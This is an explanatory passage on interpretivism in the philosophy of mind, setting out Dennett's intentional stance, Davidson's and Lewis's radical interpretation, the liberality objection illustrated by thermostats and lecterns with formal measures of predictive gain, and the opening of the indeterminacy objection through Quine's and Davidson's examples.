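# Interpretivism about belief and desire: the liberality and indeterminacy objections

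## What interpretivism says about beliefs and desires

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that to believe or desire something is to be correctly interpretable as believing or desiring it. If the best interpretation of a person's behaviour includes the belief that it is raining, then the person has that belief, and nothing further needs to be found inside their head. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson did most to develop the idea, from the 1970s onwards. David Lewis developed a closely related account, though philosophers disagree about whether it is a form of interpretivism. Many authors call interpretivism "interpretationism".

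Ana gets up from her desk and opens the fridge because she wants milk for her coffee and believes there is some in there. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short. These are mental states about a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The proposition gives the attitude its content. Ana's belief has the content that there is milk in the fridge, and she could hope or doubt the same thing. Her belief and her desire explain her action only together. If she had believed there was milk but hadn't wanted any, she would have stayed at her desk.

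In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and can confirm it only by that strategy's success. He rejects the choice between two accounts of what makes it true that someone has a belief, which people tend to treat as the only options. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter about which outsiders can make good guesses. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends on the interests of the person asking.

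### Three stances and one strategy

An observer can predict what a system will do by taking what Dennett calls the physical stance, which means finding out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the design stance, the observer skips the physics and assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance. When the design stance is impractical too, the observer can take the intentional stance and treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

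Dennett calls the use of this stance the intentional strategy, and its steps have a fixed order. To predict what Ana will do, an observer first decides to treat her as rational. The observer then works out what beliefs she ought to have, given her place in the world and her purposes. The working rule is to credit her with every truth that is relevant to her interests and that her experience has made available to her. For example, if she unpacked the shopping this morning, the observer credits her with the belief that there is milk in the fridge. The observer next works out what desires she ought to have, starting from a basic list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others) and adding desires for whatever she believes are the best means to these. Finally, the observer works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predicts that Ana will do it.

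The observer starts from the beliefs and desires Ana ought to have, so her false beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, which will cite mostly true beliefs. If she is wrong about the milk, it is because she correctly remembers putting it away and has not heard that her flatmate finished it. The observer also starts by assuming that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never contradicts herself, and relaxes these assumptions when her behavior requires it. The resulting predictions are often coarse. A chess player can seldom predict an opponent's exact move this way, but can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

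Dennett's thesis comes in two parts, which one can write as biconditionals:

- *x* is a believer if and only if an observer using the intentional strategy could predict *x*'s behaviour reliably and in quantity.
- *x* believes that *p* if and only if *x* is a believer and *p* is among the beliefs in the most predictive interpretation of *x*.

Dennett holds that being predictable in this way is all there is to believing, which is a stronger claim than that the two sides always go together. *x* doesn't have to be a person or an animal. Dennett counts a thermostat as a degenerate case of a believer, but he excludes a lectern, since anyone could predict that it will stay put without attributing a desire to it.

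Robert Nozick raised the worry that this makes belief depend on how clever the observer is. He asked Dennett to imagine Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement particle by particle, without using the concepts of belief and desire. Are humans not believers from the Martian point of view? Dennett replies that such Martians would be missing something. They foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they overlook a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work doesn't depend on them. This reply seems right, but it establishes only that the pattern is real. Someone could accept that and still deny that exhibiting the pattern is enough for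 having beliefs.

### Davidson's interpreter and Lewis's Karl

Davidson approached belief through language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his "radical interpreter", who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out from scratch both what the speaker means and what the speaker believes. The evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances, for example that someone holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the speaker means by it and what the speaker believes. The speaker may mean that it is raining and believe it, or may mean that the sun is shining and be wrong about the weather.

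The interpreter solves this problem with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpretation should make a subject's attitudes come out largely true and reasonable. The interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain, attributes the belief that it is raining, and so arrives at a meaning for the sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence, which requires the interpreter to find consistency in the speaker's thought, and a principle of correspondence, which requires the interpreter to take the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. A reasonable belief can still be false, as when a sensible person has misleading evidence. In such cases Davidson lets the interpreter attribute an error if that makes the speaker easier to understand.

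A single observation settles little, because the word "regnet" appears in other sentences and a reading that works for one may fail for another. The interpreter has to test a whole theory of the speaker's words and beliefs against the whole record, revising its account of either as needed, so attitudes come as a system. Davidson adds that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn, which is why Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, counts him as an interpretivist. Byrne also objects that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, and if the interpreter may not start with the contents of beliefs, it is hard to see why this attitude should be admissible as evidence.

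In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and none about his attitudes, and sets the task of solving for Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. The physical facts include Karl's movements, the light and sound that reach him, the particles that compose him and his entire physical history, along with the causal and counterfactual connections among these. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", meaning how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's attitudes and meanings, rather than how anyone could discover them. The all-knowing solver is only a way of dramatising that question.

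Of his six constraints on a solution, two bear most directly on attitudes. Lewis's version of Charity asks that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, including the mistakes that anyone with his evidence and training would have made. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis hopes to make this exact with decision theory. Let *C* stand for Karl's degrees of belief and *V* for the strength of his desires. One standard formula for the expected utility of an act *a*, with a sum over its possible outcomes *o*, is

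$$EU(a) = \sum_o C(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

An assignment of *C* and *V* passes if no alternative open to Karl has a higher expected utility than what he does. Suppose he walks to the fridge, and the assignment values finding milk there at 10, the walk itself at −1 and staying put at 0. If it gives him 0.9 confidence that there is milk, the walk has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and makes sense. If it gives him 0.05, the expected utility is −0.5, lower than for staying put, so the solver has to change either the belief or the desire. If no assignment satisfies every constraint perfectly, the solver looks for the best compromise.

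Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because it treats Karl in isolation. Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in an inner state that plays the role of that belief in people generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave it out. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Edward Elliott takes this to make Lewis a functionalist, who counts as an interpretivist only if the label covers everyone who thinks that standards of rationality help to define the attitudes. Byrne denies outright that Lewis is an interpretivist. Taken by itself, the 1974 version is still the most exact account available of an interpretation that the facts select.

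### Whose interpretation counts

The phrase "correctly interpretable" does not specify who the interpreter is, and interpretivists have given different answers. Devin Sanchez Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, ties belief to actual interpreters. For Curry, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in a pattern that fits the model some actual attributor uses to make sense of people. Belief depends on fit with this model, not on the attributor's passing verdict. But without attributors and their models there would be no beliefs, much as a peach would not be nutritious in a world without digestive systems, even if its chemistry were the same. Curry's reason is that nothing else unifies a believer's untidy dispositions into a single belief. On this view, a parishioner may believe one thing relative to the priest and another relative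 to the deacon, and a world with no interpreters contains no believers, which many people will find hard to accept.

Others appeal to an ideal interpreter, who knows all the facts that interpretation may draw on and makes no mistakes. In Byrne's formulation, slightly shortened, *x* believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to *x*. The information cannot include *x*'s attitudes, or the claim becomes trivial. Byrne argues that such an interpreter would miss some beliefs. For example, a walker might glimpse a rabbit, show no sign of it and forget it before getting home. The walker did believe there was a rabbit, and would have reported it to a hunter on the path, but nothing in the walker's actual behaviour reveals this. Similarly, someone with extraordinary senses and excellent evidence that nobody is observing him may believe that he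 is unobserved, but he would lose that belief if an observer were present. Byrne thinks that these cases, together with the problem of how the interpreter is to learn the subject's language, are conclusive against this form of interpretivism. However, he directs them at the appeal to an interpreter and does not challenge the claim that a subject's mental states depend on how the subject is disposed to behave.

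That suggests dropping the interpreter. On the best-theory reading, *x* has an attitude if and only if the best theory of *x*'s behaviour includes it, whether or not anyone is there to state the theory. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) uses a formulation of this kind, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman call such a view "objective interpretationism". The rabbit is no longer a problem, because the theory has to cover what the walker would have told the hunter, and no one has to observe the man who thinks he is unobserved. Dennett's "most predictive interpretation" fits this reading well, given what he tells the Martians. The reading's weak point is the word "best". A theory can be accurate, or simple, or make the subject look rational, and the biconditional is only as definite as the rule for trading these off.

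### Neighbouring theories

Functionalists hold that an attitude is an internal state with a certain causal role, whatever the state is made of. Ana's belief is whichever of her states is typically caused by seeing milk in the fridge and, given a desire for milk, typically sends her to the kitchen. An interpretivist can rely on just the pattern in what she does and would do, so Lederman and Mahowald take the view to require no particular inner correlates, nor consciousness or intelligence. The two views can differ about unusual individuals. On Lewis's view, a total paralytic can be in pain because the paralytic's inner state plays the pain role in other people, whereas a theory that looks only at what this one person is disposed to do has little basis for saying so. Some interpretivists add conditions about what goes on inside. William Child distinguishes these "supplemented" versions from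 "pure" ones, a distinction that appears in *AI Wellbeing* (2025).

A more demanding realism holds that the brain contains a language of thought, in which each belief is a state with parts arranged much like the words of a sentence. This is one form of representationalism, the view that beliefs consist in inner representations. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a 2011 estimate by Eric Schwitzgebel that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism. Dennett separates two empirical claims. He thinks it is beyond serious doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, but he treats the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it as a further hypothesis. He expects some version of this hypothesis to prove correct, because a finite brain that keeps learning new things must have some compact and extendable way of representing them, and human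 language is the only model of one we have. But he does not regard the hypothesis as settled, and on his view Ana would still believe that there is milk in the fridge if it turned out to be false.

Fictionalists differ from interpretivists in regarding talk of attitudes as useful but, strictly speaking, untrue. Byrne finds hints of this view in Dennett's 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", though not in the later work, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies it to conversational software. An interpretivist and a fictionalist may agree on every prediction about Ana. The interpretivist takes the success of those predictions to make it literally true that she has the belief, while the fictionalist takes it as a good reason to keep saying that she does. So a fictionalist can say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without claiming that it literally does, while an interpretivist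 who says so is making that claim.

### Two separate objections

The liberality objection is that interpretivism attributes attitudes to things that have none, because many things behave in ways that fit some attribution. The indeterminacy objection is that rival interpretations can fit a subject's behaviour equally well, so that interpretivism leaves no fact about which attitudes the subject has.

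Dennett's two biconditionals show why the liberality and indeterminacy objections are independent. Liberality concerns the biconditional that settles who is a believer, and indeterminacy the one that settles what a believer believes. Even if a perfect test counted people but not thermostats as believers, two incompatible interpretations of the same person could still tie for best. And even if every system had exactly one best interpretation, a thermostat would have one too, so it would have a determinate belief, such as that the room is too cold.

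## The liberality objection: beliefs that come too cheaply

On Dennett's account, if an observer can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in quantity by treating it as a rational agent, then the system has beliefs and desires, whatever else it may lack. The liberality objection attacks this claim. Applied to a thermostat, it runs as follows:

1. If interpretivism is true, then anything whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires has beliefs and desires.
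2. An observer can reliably predict a thermostat's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.
3. Thermostats have no beliefs or desires.
4. So interpretivism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an interpretivist has to reject one of them. Some accept that thermostats have beliefs. Others replace the version of interpretivism in premise 1 with a stricter one that requires more than successful prediction.

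### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that thermostats have beliefs, partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. His example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy credits it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. The attribution meets his conditions, since the beliefs are consistent, arise from observation and lead to action that serves the goal.

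McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. He sees a modest benefit in doing so for thermostats in general, because different designs measure temperature in different ways while the three beliefs stay the same. The benefit is larger for more complicated systems. When it got too hot upstairs in his house, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

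In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) rejects McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs and considers any theory that implies it false. He holds that the study of the mind has to begin by accepting that people have beliefs and that devices such as thermostats and telephones don't. He admits that he asserts this without argument, but he asks readers to consider what real beliefs are like. They can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and the "hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for any of these. He adds that if thermostats had beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

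McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He would do so only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, which is sometimes true of thermostats. An adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, and the child will understand. Cars are more complex than thermostats, yet McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs to them. So Searle's worry that minds would be everywhere doesn't apply to McCarthy's view as it stands. Searle's premise that thermostats have no beliefs is harder to answer, because most people are more confident of it than of any theory of belief.

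Dennett gives a longer list of things the intentional strategy works on. A clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. In places with late spring storms, he advises planting apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, so one can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. Dennett admits that the list mixes serious attributions with metaphors and perhaps outright frauds. But he declines to separate the real believers from the things people merely find it convenient to treat as believers, because he thinks the task would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision.

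### What disqualifies the lectern

Dennett needs to exclude some things from counting as believers, and his test case is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could interpret the lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett says that if this is enough to make the lectern a believer, then anything is one.

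A mathematical result supports him. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, represent an attribution of attitudes as an imaginary environment that the system takes itself to be in, together with a signal that marks success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once. They show that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if we attribute to a system a goal that nothing it does could affect, whatever it does is optimal. A stricter condition would require the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one. The systems with an attribution that meets this condition are exactly the deterministic ones, which would include the lectern and an ideal thermostat.

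This is harmless for McGregor and colleagues, who want to describe how systems behave *as if* they were agents and take no position on which ones really are. But an interpretivist who takes attributions to be literally true needs something stronger than fit. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) doesn't provide it either. Instead of comparing predictions, it requires that a system's physical dynamics be consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. This is stricter than McGregor and colleagues' approach, because the system's internal states have to track what it supposedly believes, but it is still a kind of fit.

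Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives people no predictive power they didn't already have. They knew it would do nothing and chose them to match. Pushing the lectern to the other side of the room shows this. If it wanted to stay where it was, it should resist or come back. It does neither, so the interpreter has to add that it has changed its mind about where the centre of the civilised world is. Attributing beliefs and desires to a clam can be of some use because the attribution comes first and the prediction follows.

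The proposal is that attitudes require predictive gain, meaning that attributing them must improve prediction beyond what a simpler description of the same system allows. But the size of the improvement seems to depend on who is predicting, as Dennett himself points out. Someone with little mechanical aptitude may find it handy to think of the thermostat as wanting the room to be warm, whereas an engineer can understand the mechanism completely without doing so. A cleverer engineer might manage the same with a computer, and an all-knowing physicist could do it with a human body.

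Dennett had earlier invited this reading. In a passage quoted in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts some computers as intentional systems because the intentional stance predicts their behaviour "most efficiently", and he treats the stance's success as a pragmatic matter. But a strategy that is efficient for one person may waste another's time. If the relevant observer is whoever is present, a machine could lose its beliefs when a better engineer walks into the room, which Dennett agrees would be intolerable. If the relevant observer is a perfect physicist, the stance adds nothing to predictions about anyone, and people have no more beliefs than lecterns do.

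### The Martians and the telephone call

Nozick's Martians, who can predict every human movement from physics alone, are perfect observers of this kind. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern, and he develops the point by imagining a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and she says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. From this, the Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

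The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating an enormous number of interactions. It has to work out, for instance, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire, the Earthling's success on so little information would look like magic. The Earthling's prediction works because the caller's desire to get home with the wine makes most of the details irrelevant. The caller could take another road or go to another shop and the prediction would still come true.

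Dennett notices a flaw in his story, since a Martian who bets with an Earthling must already treat the Earthling as having beliefs. He could fix this by disguising the Earthling as a Martian. But he thinks the flaw is instructive, because beings who observe, predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, even if they can also take the physical stance.

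This reply changes the question from whether attributing attitudes helps a particular observer to whether it captures a regularity that other descriptions leave out, so the answer no longer depends on who is watching. But thermostats may then count as having beliefs again. Some thermostats use a strip of metal that bends as it warms and others use an electronic sensor, and a Martian who tracked only particles would miss what they have in common, as McCarthy's remark about the variety of designs implies. However, we can state what they have in common without mentioning beliefs: the heat goes on when the temperature falls below the setting. No comparably simple rule covers what Mrs Gardner's caller will do. An interpretivist who wants to exclude thermostats should therefore compare the intentional stance with the best simpler description at any level, including the design stance, and not just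 with physics.

### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a test of this kind. He asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would go deeper and could be more precise. Bennett thinks Dennett sometimes answers that we often don't know the chemistry, and sometimes that we need no justification for looking at things however we like. He thinks the second answer is what lets thermostats count as having beliefs. His own answer is that explanations in terms of thoughts and wants group together episodes that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected. Under his "unity condition", attitude concepts are legitimate only when they do this.

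Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that the creature wants food. Now take an animal that gets food in many different ways in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. The situations are alike in that the animal can do something in each to get food, and its movements are alike in that they tend to get it. Nobody can describe the pattern without mentioning food-getting, and Bennett thinks this justifies saying that the animal wants food and thinks its movements will provide it. The pattern also supports predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow".

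Animals make mistakes, so Bennett refines the description. The relevant situations are those that, to the animal's senses, resemble ones in which it could get food. The relevant movements are those that would probably get food if the resemblance were not misleading. An animal that pounces on a decoy therefore still fits the pattern.

A thermostat fails the test. The rule that its switch closes whenever the temperature drops below 65 degrees covers all the facts, even though one can also say that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Lightning seems to fail too, since the physics of electrical discharge already covers its various paths. The clam is a harder case. If it closes in response to only one kind of stimulus, it is like the sea creature, but if it closes in response to various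 stimuli that have only danger in common, it has a weak claim to pass.

The unity condition doesn't depend on what an observer knows. The engineer and the Martian may both be able to explain every single episode of the animal's food-seeking, and it would remain true that no one stimulus-response rule covers them all. For this reason Bennett suggests that Dennett stop talking about a "stance", which makes him sound less of a realist than he is. The condition's weakness is that it doesn't specify what counts as one rule. Someone with enough patience could write a long list of stimuli and responses that covered everything the animal did in its lifetime. Bennett clearly doesn't mean to count such a list as a single rule, but then there has to be some way of judging when a list has become too long. (Whether something that really did work from a stored list would have attitudes is a separate question,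 about internal structure.)

### Measuring predictive gain

One way to make the comparison exact is to write down two models of a system, one that attributes attitudes and one that doesn't, and see which gives a higher probability to what the system actually did. Suppose that an animal in a maze comes to 20 forks, each with two branches. The agent model assumes that the animal wants the food at the centre and knows the way, and gives it a probability of 0.9 of taking the right branch at each fork. The rival model treats each choice as a coin toss. If the animal takes the right branch at 18 of the 20 forks, the ratio of the two probabilities is

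$$\frac{0.9^{18} \times 0.1^{2}}{0.5^{20}} \approx \frac{0.0015}{0.00000095} \approx 1{,}570$$

By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should now favour the agent model by about 1,570 to 1. If the animal keeps performing as well, each further fork adds to the evidence at about the same rate.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this method with more careful models on both sides. Their agent model averages over all error rates, since one could otherwise pick whichever rate fits best after seeing the results. In the maze example, this changes the agent model's probability to 1 in 3,990 and lowers the ratio from 1,570 to about 263. The model also averages over the goals the system might have. They compare the agent with a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs. A device is a much stronger alternative than a coin toss because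 it can learn any fixed pattern of reactions.

The result for the thermostat depends heavily on which rival model is used. Suppose the thermostat responds correctly to 20 temperature readings. A model on which it wants the room at the set temperature is then favored over a coin toss by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, to one, so the thermostat looks even more like an agent than the animal does. But a device model with the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" predicts the responses equally well. The ratio between the agent and device models is exactly 1, so the result depends on how plausible each model was to begin with. If one gives simpler descriptions more weight, the simpler model is favored. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure that takes the accuracy of the best predictions from a given utility function and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing. This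 measure may be useful for other purposes, but it gives a reliable thermostat a high score, so it won't help with the liberality objection.

The thermostat's device description is not clearly the simpler one. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the device description, "if the temperature is below the command, start heating", and the goal description, "make sure the temperature is close to the command", are about equally simple. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. The goal description is simpler for the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well just by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go"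 is short. This agrees with Bennett's view that what matters is whether the goal unifies the behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, where the experimenter moves a triangle among walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device model, the triangle's move depends on what is in the next cell and on its last move, which allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. Under the agent model, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives each model's surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the moves. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means that the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

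| What the triangle does | Device model | Agent model | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
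| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these results match what people would say. The path straight to the balloon favours the agent model by about 940 to 1. A simple reaction explains the wall-follower better than a desire to avoid walls does. The results in the last two rows depend on the choice of models. The agent model wins on the trajectory that changes direction only because this version of it allows goals to change. With a fixed goal, its surprise is 92.1 and the device model wins. For the random moves, giving each of the four directions equal probability would produce a surprise of 138.6, lower than either model's, so the comparison only ranks two poor descriptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the tests were confined to small grid worlds, and tries a related method in more complex environments.

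The problem of the cleverer observer also arises in the mathematics. Orseau and colleagues consider a device model that includes every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs work out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then do it. Such a program predicts as well as the agent model does, and its only disadvantage is a fixed penalty for its extra length, so the agent model's advantage is limited however long anyone watches. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens the effect. But if the agent model is not penalised for planning, almost everything may then look like an agent, so they consider penalising it too. How many agents there are would then depend partly on the size of that penalty.

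However, a program that contains a goal and plans how to achieve it seems closer to a detailed version of the claim that the system has a goal than to a rival. If one excludes such programs, the agent model's lead over the rival model can keep growing as people and most animals do more things, and reasonable differences in starting assumptions soon stop mattering. Those differences continue to matter for a thermostat, because watching it for longer never separates the two models.

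Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, because the answer depends on the observer's prior beliefs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, since any such measure indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The measures do work this way, but the result isn't up to the observer, because once someone has specified the two models and their starting weights, how well each predicts the system is a matter of fact. It remains open which models and weights an interpretivist should use in saying what belief is, and the verdict on borderline cases such as the thermostat will depend on that choice.

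### No magic moment

Dennett's considered reply is to accept the thermostat as a minimal case. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, then says that even this is too generous, since the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same device could control the water level in a tank, which raises the question of what its states are about. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device can reach its belief-like states in more ways and use them for more purposes. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into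 something that really represents the world around it, and he regards the enormous differences between thermostats and people as differences of degree.

McCarthy compares leaving thermostats out of a theory of belief to leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system. Nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a single object, but a theory of number that omitted 0 and 1 would be worse. This is a good reason for a theory of belief to cover simple cases, but it can cover thermostats by assigning them zero belief. Bennett agrees that whether attitude explanations are justified is a matter of degree, but holds that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't settle which of them is right, just as the lack of one between a bald head and a full head of hair doesn't show that a completely bald man has a little hair.

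If attitudes require predictive gain, Bennett's position looks better. A simple thermostat has a gain of about zero, because a plain rule predicts what it does just as well. Dennett's improved thermostat has some gain. An observer who knows that it wants the house warm at low cost can predict that it will look for a cheaper dealer when prices rise, and no simple reaction rule covers that along with everything else it does. So an interpretivist can be a gradualist and still say that ordinary thermostats have no beliefs. But some cases near the bottom of the scale, perhaps including clams, will then have no definite answer.

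Some interpretivists may still prefer to grant the thermostat its minimal beliefs. Searle would count this as a refutation, but the gradualist can explain away some of the intuition that thermostats have no beliefs. People may be reacting to how little the attribution achieves and to the absence of what usually comes with belief, such as doubt and reasoning. Searle also complains that a theory that grants beliefs to thermostats can't explain what is special about minds. The gradualist can answer that richer and more varied patterns set minds apart.

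The concession does, however, weaken the role Dennett gives belief in his account of responsibility. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett says that people are responsible agents only if they can truly be said to have beliefs, desires and intentions. He treats these states as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, so a thermostat could have beliefs without being responsible for anything. But the less it takes to have beliefs, the less we show about people's responsibility by showing that they have them. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as Mrs Gardner does, then her responsibility must rest mostly on other things about her. An interpretivist can avoid this problem with thermostats and lecterns by requiring that attributing beliefs improve prediction. This requirement is less help with markets or humanity as a whole, since attributing goals to them might improve prediction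 a good deal, and many people would be just as reluctant to call them believers.

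## The indeterminacy objection: rival interpretations of the same behaviour

Underdetermination means that the available evidence doesn't settle which account is correct, whether or not there is a fact. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning of his death, because the evidence is gone, but he either sneezed or he didn't. Indeterminacy means that there is no fact about which account is correct. If Conan Doyle never wrote about whether Sherlock Holmes sneezed on a certain morning, there is no answer, because the answer could depend only on what Conan Doyle wrote.

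The indeterminacy objection is that interpretivism leaves some of people's beliefs and desires in the same position as Holmes's sneeze:

1. For some people, two incompatible interpretations fit all the facts that interpretation may draw on, and fit them equally well.
2. If interpretivism is true, what people believe and desire depends only on which interpretation best fits those facts.
3. So if interpretivism is true, there is no fact about which of the two interpretations gives these people's beliefs and desires.
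4. There is a fact about this.
5. So interpretivism is false.

Premise 1 describes an extreme kind of underdetermination, in which the tie survives all the relevant facts and not just the ones somebody has collected. Premise 2 turns this into indeterminacy. Someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain can accept that two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well and still say that the brain settles which one is true. An interpretivist who counts only behaviour can't give that answer. Much of Premise 4's appeal comes from the first-person perspective, since Ana doesn't seem to need an interpreter to know that she wants milk.

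W. V. O. Quine, whose work on translation started this debate, had to defend the step from underdetermination to indeterminacy against Noam Chomsky. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Chomsky pointed out that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine agreed that all possible evidence leaves room for more than one physics. But he thought that once people have adopted a physics, it fixes all the facts there are, and that translation remains open even then. Two translators could accept the same physics, know everything it implies about a speaker, and still translate the speaker differently. Quine held that a question has no correct answer if the physical facts don't settle it, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. An interpretivist can reach this conclusion without Quine's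 physicalism by relying on premise 2 instead. However, Quine counted only a speaker's dispositions to accept or reject sentences as relevant to translation. An interpretivist who admits more facts should expect fewer cases in which rival interpretations fit equally well.

### Rabbits and Rome

Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator writes down "rabbit", and further trials support this, since the speaker accepts the word whenever a rabbit is present and rejects it when there is only an owl. But a second translator could write down "undetached rabbit part", because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts. Pointing to the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't decide between the translations. The phrase that the first translator renders as "is the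 same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the speaker should say yes on both translations.

Davidson gave a tidier example. Suppose one interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Another takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate to apply to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. Both interpreters count "Rome is a city in Italy" as true, and for the same reason. The trick is general. Let *f* be any rule that pairs each object with exactly one object, leaving none out. Let each name refer to *f* of its usual referent, and let each predicate apply to *f* of the things it usually applies to. Then for any name *a* and predicate *F*,

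$$f(a) \in \{f(x) : x \in F\} \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a \in F$$

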